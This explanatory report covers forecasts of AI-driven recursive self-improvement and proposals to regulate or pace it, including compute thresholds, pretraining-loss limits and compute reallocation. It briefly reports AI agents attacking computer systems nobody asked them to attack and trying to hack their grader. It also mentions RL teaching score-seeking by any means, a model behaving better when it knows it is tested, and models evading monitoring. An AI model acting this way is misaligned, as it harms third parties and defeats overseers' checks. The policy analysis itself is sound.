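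In December 2025, Kokotajlo leaned towards thinking that the faster progress since 2024 was temporary. He reasoned that companies could not keep expanding RL at the same rate once it used most of their training compute, so the pace should fall back towards its long-run average. METR found the opposite, at least at Anthropic.

### What the published probabilities refer to

Forecasters have given probabilities for several different events that people call RSI or an intelligence explosion. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters about a threefold acceleration before 2029, defined as a two-year period in which effective compute grows by at least the same factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Acceleration from any cause counts, including chips, although both groups thought a big speed-up in chips was unlikely.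 The two years must begin by the start of 2027 to end before 2029.

Clark's forecast, reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, is about full automation at any speed. By contrast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports Erdil's and Kokotajlo's views on an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Such an explosion requires both rapid progress and a very high level of ability.

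| Forecaster | Probability | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in the METR survey | 20% (median) | Threefold acceleration for two years | Before 2029 |
| Superforecasters in the METR survey | 8% (median) | Threefold acceleration for two years | Before 2029 |
| Clark | Over 60% | AI trains its successor without human help | End of 2028 |
| Erdil | About 20% | Intelligence explosion leads to AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 |
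| Kokotajlo | Over 50% | Intelligence explosion leads to AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 |

Clark and Erdil therefore disagree less than it appears from their numbers. Someone who accepted Clark's 60% for full automation, and Davidson and Houlden's 60% for acceleration afterwards, would put the chance of an acceleration that starts this way at 36%. The chance that it also went far enough before 2029 would be lower, and could well be close to Erdil's 20%. But the two do disagree about when AI will be able to do the work, since Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

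The survey is small and more than a year old, and some participants seem to have understood the questions differently. It also predates most of the evidence that AI is speeding up research inside the companies. The probabilities from individuals are judgements that nobody can yet check against a record of similar events.

### Observations that would tell the routes apart

The clearest test would come if a leading company's chip supply grew more slowly while its AI systems did most of the research. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic progress adjusts to a change in compute growth with a half-life of months, so progress would soon slow too. If software improvements could sustain progress, the company would keep its pace. OpenAI's projected slowdown in chip supply growth after 2028 could provide such a test. Smaller companies with few chips provide a poorer test because they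 can copy the leaders.

Forecasters could tell whether a software loop was accelerating by tracking how long efficiency takes to double at a fixed amount of training compute. This doubling time shrinks if r is above 1 and grows if r is below 1. The test works only once AI does nearly all the research, because before then each newly automated step can shorten the doubling time without any lasting acceleration. A temporary spurt would appear as a few short doubling times followed by longer ones.

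If revenue drives the process, progress should speed up some time after large deliveries of chips and slow down when customers or lenders provide less money. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would be evidence that powerful AI will arrive earlier, and growth of twofold or less would be evidence that it will arrive later. Todd calculated that early in 2026 revenue was growing at a rate of eightfold a year.

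Detecting narrow acceleration requires measuring AI on tasks that software cannot score. Participants in the METR survey thought they would learn little from a high score on day-long research tasks, because many already expected one by 2027. They gave more weight to open-ended projects that take a month. If AI outperformed human researchers on those, the experts would put the chance of a threefold acceleration at 20.5% and the superforecasters at 18%, which would remove most of the disagreement between the two groups.

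## What each route implies for regulation and agreements to slow down

If AI improved only through larger training runs, governments could control its pace by limiting those runs. Lawmakers wrote most of the rules on frontier AI when this looked roughly true. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were still assuming that more pretraining was the way to more advanced AI, while companies were turning to other methods, such as having models reason for longer. The more progress comes from those other methods, the less governments can control it with rules based on the number of operations in a training run.

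### Why laws count training operations

Training compute appeals to lawmakers because a company can estimate it fairly well with a rule of thumb before the run starts, whereas nobody can test what a model can do until it exists. Compute is also expensive and hard to hide. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 32,000 chips for three months. That takes a large data centre, and the suppliers of its chips and electricity would know about it. Universities and small companies don't do training runs this large, so a high threshold doesn't affect them.

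The European Union's threshold has applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

| Law | Training compute | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. |
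| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. With annual revenue above $500 million, it must also publish and follow a safety framework. |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. |

Besides pretraining, the European count of training compute includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, and the Californian one includes reinforcement learning. Neither includes the compute that a finished model uses to answer questions, and a better scaffold doesn't change either count.

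### How well the thresholds work on each route

As algorithms improve, a given capability takes less training compute, so models that have it eventually fall below any fixed threshold. Take a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after 1 year | After 2 years | Time until it falls below the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 40 months |
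| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |

A fixed threshold won't work for long, and how lawmakers should change it depends on its purpose. If it is meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger, it has to fall every year, until it covers companies far smaller than today's leaders. If it is meant to cover only the most advanced models, it has to follow the size of the leaders' training runs, which can shrink as well as grow.

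Most of Anthropic's 2026 models already fall below the training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in California's law. Since June, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, according to 机器之心. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, they would make up for that tenfold cut in 15 months. Anthropic may still be covered by California's law, which applies to a developer once it has trained any model above 10²⁶ FLOP. But a developer must publish a report with a new model only if that model is itself above that threshold.

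Reinforcement learning counts toward training compute, but it can add a lot of capability for few operations. In the earlier hypothetical example, RL added 4% to the compute used for pretraining. A model that took 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain would still be under California's threshold after such a stage, however much it had improved. Scaffolds need no training, so they add nothing to the count. The Darwin Gödel Machine evolved a scaffold that tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on a set of bug fixes.

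RSI also raises a timing problem, because a company can use a new model for research long before selling access to it. The European Act mainly covers models that companies place on the market, so it may not cover a model that stays inside the company. California's law goes further by requiring large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and to send the state summaries of what they find.

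Thresholds can still be useful as a first filter. They determine which companies have to test and report, and the tests provide evidence about whether a model is dangerous. On this view, it matters little that a threshold is a poor measure of capability, as long as it covers the right companies.

Governments can also correct the filter. The European Commission can change its compute threshold, add a model below it, or accept a company's argument that a model above it poses no systemic risk. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them. Yearly revisions may be too slow if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year. California's revenue test should stay useful longer, because better algorithms don't reduce a company's income, but it would miss a new company with a strong model and few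 customers.

A filter usually doesn't slow AI development, because a company that has done its tests and filed its reports can go on as fast as before. Slowing down requires a limit, and in autumn 2026 the leading companies began to argue publicly about what to limit.

### The call for pacing

Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of frontier AI without stopping it. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for it in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software that graded them. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could do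 catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He argued that an extra year or two of work on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend, could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan starts with verification, in which each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei notes that some agreements between competitors are legally difficult and would need government support. A limit on the rate of progress would in principle cover every route, but someone would have to choose how to measure that rate.

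The choice of measure could favour some companies over others. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that competition pushes companies to take risks, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader may gain from a rule that holds everyone to the same pace, and any company may prefer a measure that makes it look good.

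### A limit on pretraining loss

In November, Pachocki proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and would cross each one only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

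OpenAI could soon reach a loss of 0.70. Its best internal model in November had a loss of 0.732, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham find that the company's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. At that rate, it would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months. At the 2022 to 2025 rate of about 0.022 a year, it would take almost a year and a half.

Limiting loss has an advantage over limiting training compute because it would also cover better pretraining algorithms and better data, which lower the loss even if the training run stays the same size. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR staff member, speaking personally, who preferred loss to compute for roughly this reason.

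Comparing companies is harder because their models split text into tokens differently. If a model treats "chocolate" as one token and gives it a probability of one tenth, its loss is 2.30. An equally good model that splits the word into two tokens has the same total loss but an average of only 1.15 per token. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit. Companies could avoid this by dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens and by testing every model on the same text.

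It is also unclear where to set the limit. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, as Yudkowsky remarked when OpenAI published its figures. Pachocki extrapolated the window of 0.68 to 0.70 from recent progress and doesn't claim to know which capabilities it will bring.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied in December that loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. His first objection is that loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was more capable.

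Kaplan also thinks that companies could make their loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for a low loss. Making a finished model look weaker on a broad index of capability is harder, according to 机器之心's account of the essay. The company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors would be more likely to notice a lie.

The last objection is about safety. If companies could not improve pretraining, they would probably put more effort into RL on smaller base models. Flawed RL environments can teach a model to seek high scores by any means, so this route could be more dangerous. Kaplan's evidence is an automated audit of four Claude models that went through later training at about the same time. Lower scores mean less misbehaviour:

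| Model, from the smallest base to the largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

This is weak support for the objection. The audit compares base models of different strengths, whereas Kaplan warns about giving a small base model much more RL. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was taking a test, which could have improved its score. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

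Models with a lower loss pose a risk too. OpenAI has found that they can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this, but expects the monitoring models to improve as well and considers heavier RL the greater danger. Neither company has published a comparison that shows which risk is greater.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures: capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The capability measure reflects algorithms, data and RL, and can reflect scaffolds if the testers use good ones. But testers can apply it only once the model exists, and by then the company may already be using the model for research. The index would also need a common testing procedure. Anthropic tests Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in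 their public configuration, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

### Progress that companies store up

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, favour a limit on pre-training loss, though they think other proposals are better. But they suspect current base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could build smarter successors without breaking the limit.

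They also worry about what they call overhang. Under a limit on loss, companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods that they could not use. If the limit ended, or if somebody stole the methods, capability could quickly return to near its old trend. Other limits have a similar problem. A company that moves chips out of research can move them back, and a company that delays using a strong model still has it.

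Larsen and colleagues think the time gained would probably be worth the faster catch-up later, and some limits might last or loosen only gradually. They would prefer to restrict progress in pretraining algorithms as well, so that less of it builds up unused. This restriction would directly address the route that compute thresholds leave open, but auditors would have to judge research ideas as well as finished training runs.

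### Moving compute out of capability research

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit an input instead. They argue that any real slowdown has to reduce something that AI development needs, such as compute or labour, or make companies use it less efficiently. Their proposal would shift chips from research that makes AI more capable to other uses. They illustrate it with two invented disclosures:

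| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Some of the work done for customers also feeds into training, which brings the total for capability to 66% in the first case and 20% in the second. The first column's figure for other research, about 6% of all research compute, is fairly realistic because it matches the share that Anthropic estimated for its safety work in July.

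Companies would keep a log of every job on their chips, including who started it and which data and model it used. They would sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Alongside the totals, they would publish descriptions of a random sample of the projects they had not counted as capability research. An independent auditor would check the result. Dean and Larsen argue that, with additional measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead them.

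Deciding what counts as capability research is difficult, since a better monitoring tool may also make a model more useful. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count a harmless project than miss one that speeds up AI. They propose a definition narrower than the simplest one, which would count everything an AI company does. The narrower definition is meant to let companies keep using chips for safety research and for giving outsiders access to their models.

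Dean and Larsen estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent disaster, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

A limit on the share of a company's compute that goes to capability research also loses its effect as the company's total compute grows. Cutting the share from 66% to 15% reduces research compute more than fourfold. But if total compute grows fourfold in a year, 15% of the new total equals 60% of the old one, which is nearly what research had before. To hold research compute down for longer, the limit would have to keep falling or the company's total compute would have to stop growing.

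### Measuring the loop itself

Governments could instead track what share of AI research is done by AI. In September, Anthropic published three measurements covering this share, the oversight of agents, and the allocation of compute. It expects its figures to change if companies coordinate on pacing. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) argues that AI's share of the work and people's ability to monitor it deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

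*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a March 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposed a wider set of metrics, including how research spending divides between labour and capital, how researchers spend their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert the work. These could show whether automation speeds up capability more than safety, which a count of AI-written code cannot.

Companies have also put thresholds for automated research into their safety policies. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defined its highest level of self-improvement partly by speed. A company reaches it if AI produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. Anthropic's threshold applies when AI dramatically accelerates progress, or when the company expects it to. In an amended filing for its share sale on 10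 November, Anthropic said it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed in current models.

A threshold for speed covers acceleration from any source, so it suits RSI better than a count of operations. But speed is hard to measure, as the wide range of METR's estimate for Anthropic shows. Under a voluntary policy, the company also decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold and what to do next.

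Anthropic went further on 30 November, announcing that it would delay the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks and put the effort into security and alignment. Between August and November, its best internal model's score on the company's capability index rose by about 10 points. At that pace, six weeks of progress adds about 5 points. The delay will probably set the company back by less than that, because it can still improve its existing models through RL and better scaffolds.

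### Speed limits and waiting periods

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes turning some of these measures into law. The legislation would have five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full RSI, and pacing. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Mowshowitz also considers even Anthropic's idea of good practice far from adequate.

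A waiting period is one possible speed limit. As Faisal describes it, a company that trained a model that advances the frontier would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. This would directly lengthen the delay in the feedback loop, which helps determine how fast the loop can grow.

Suppose a company produces a new model every three months and needs each one to build the next. A mandatory 30-day wait would stretch the cycle to four months, reducing the pace by a quarter. If cycles had shrunk to one month, the same wait would halve the pace. No cycle could be shorter than 30 days, however good the software became. The rule would therefore have little effect on slow progress and a large effect on runaway progress.

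In practice the slowdown would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait. They could also improve scaffolds without training anything. A company that updates its models continuously may have no obvious date when a new model is finished, so the rule would have to define one.

### What a limit on total compute could do

Each quantity in the debate leaves some way for AI to improve:

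| What the rule measures or limits | Who uses or proposes it | What could still improve |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for one model's training | EU, California and New York, as a filter | Algorithms, scaffolds, answers with longer reasoning |
| Pretraining loss | Pachocki | RL, scaffolds, answers with longer reasoning |
| Capability after training | Kaplan, together with other measures | Abilities that the tests do not cover |
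| Time before a new model does AI research | Amodei | Work by people and older models |
| Share of compute for capability research | Dean and Larsen | Total compute, and algorithms found with the remaining share |

A company could therefore keep to any one of these limits without slowing down much, even if it wasn't trying to get around it. Combining several limits would leave companies fewer ways to improve their AI, but would also give auditors more to check.

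Total compute matters on all these routes. Training runs may shrink, but experiments, RL, long reasoning and running AI researchers all need chips. Anthropic wrote in June that large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a company can run and how quickly. It also said a shortage of compute or electricity could slow AI down.

If AI does nearly all the research, this conclusion holds whether or not thought can replace experiments. A company that loses three-quarters of its research chips can run a quarter as many experiments and a quarter as many AI researchers as before, so its research effort falls to a quarter, whatever the elasticity of substitution between them. The pace of progress falls less if adding researchers brings diminishing returns; with λ at 0.5, for example, it halves.

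Better software gradually makes up for the lost chips. Once efficiency has risen fourfold, the remaining quarter of the chips can support as much research as the whole stock did. The time a limit gains therefore depends on the return to research, r. In the earlier worked example, which assumes a fixed stock of chips and fully automated research, a thousandfold gain in efficiency took 8 years when r was 0.8 and 23 months when r was 1.25. Freezing the supply of chips would slow progress a lot at the lower value of r but only a little at the higher one.

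Chips are easier to count than ideas because few companies can make advanced ones and large data centres are conspicuous. Governments already rely on this in export controls, which Amodei wants the United States to keep while it seeks an agreement with China. But a cap on all chips would also restrict medical research and ordinary chatbots. A cap on only the chips used for AI research would avoid that, but it would require auditors who can look inside a data centre and judge what each job is for. For this reason, Dean and Larsen recommend verified reports on compute, whichever limit governments choose.

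Those reports would be more useful if companies also disclosed how long efficiency takes to double at a fixed amount of training compute. If those figures showed the software loop accelerating without new chips, governments would have to keep cutting the stock of research chips or directly restrict the use of AI in research.
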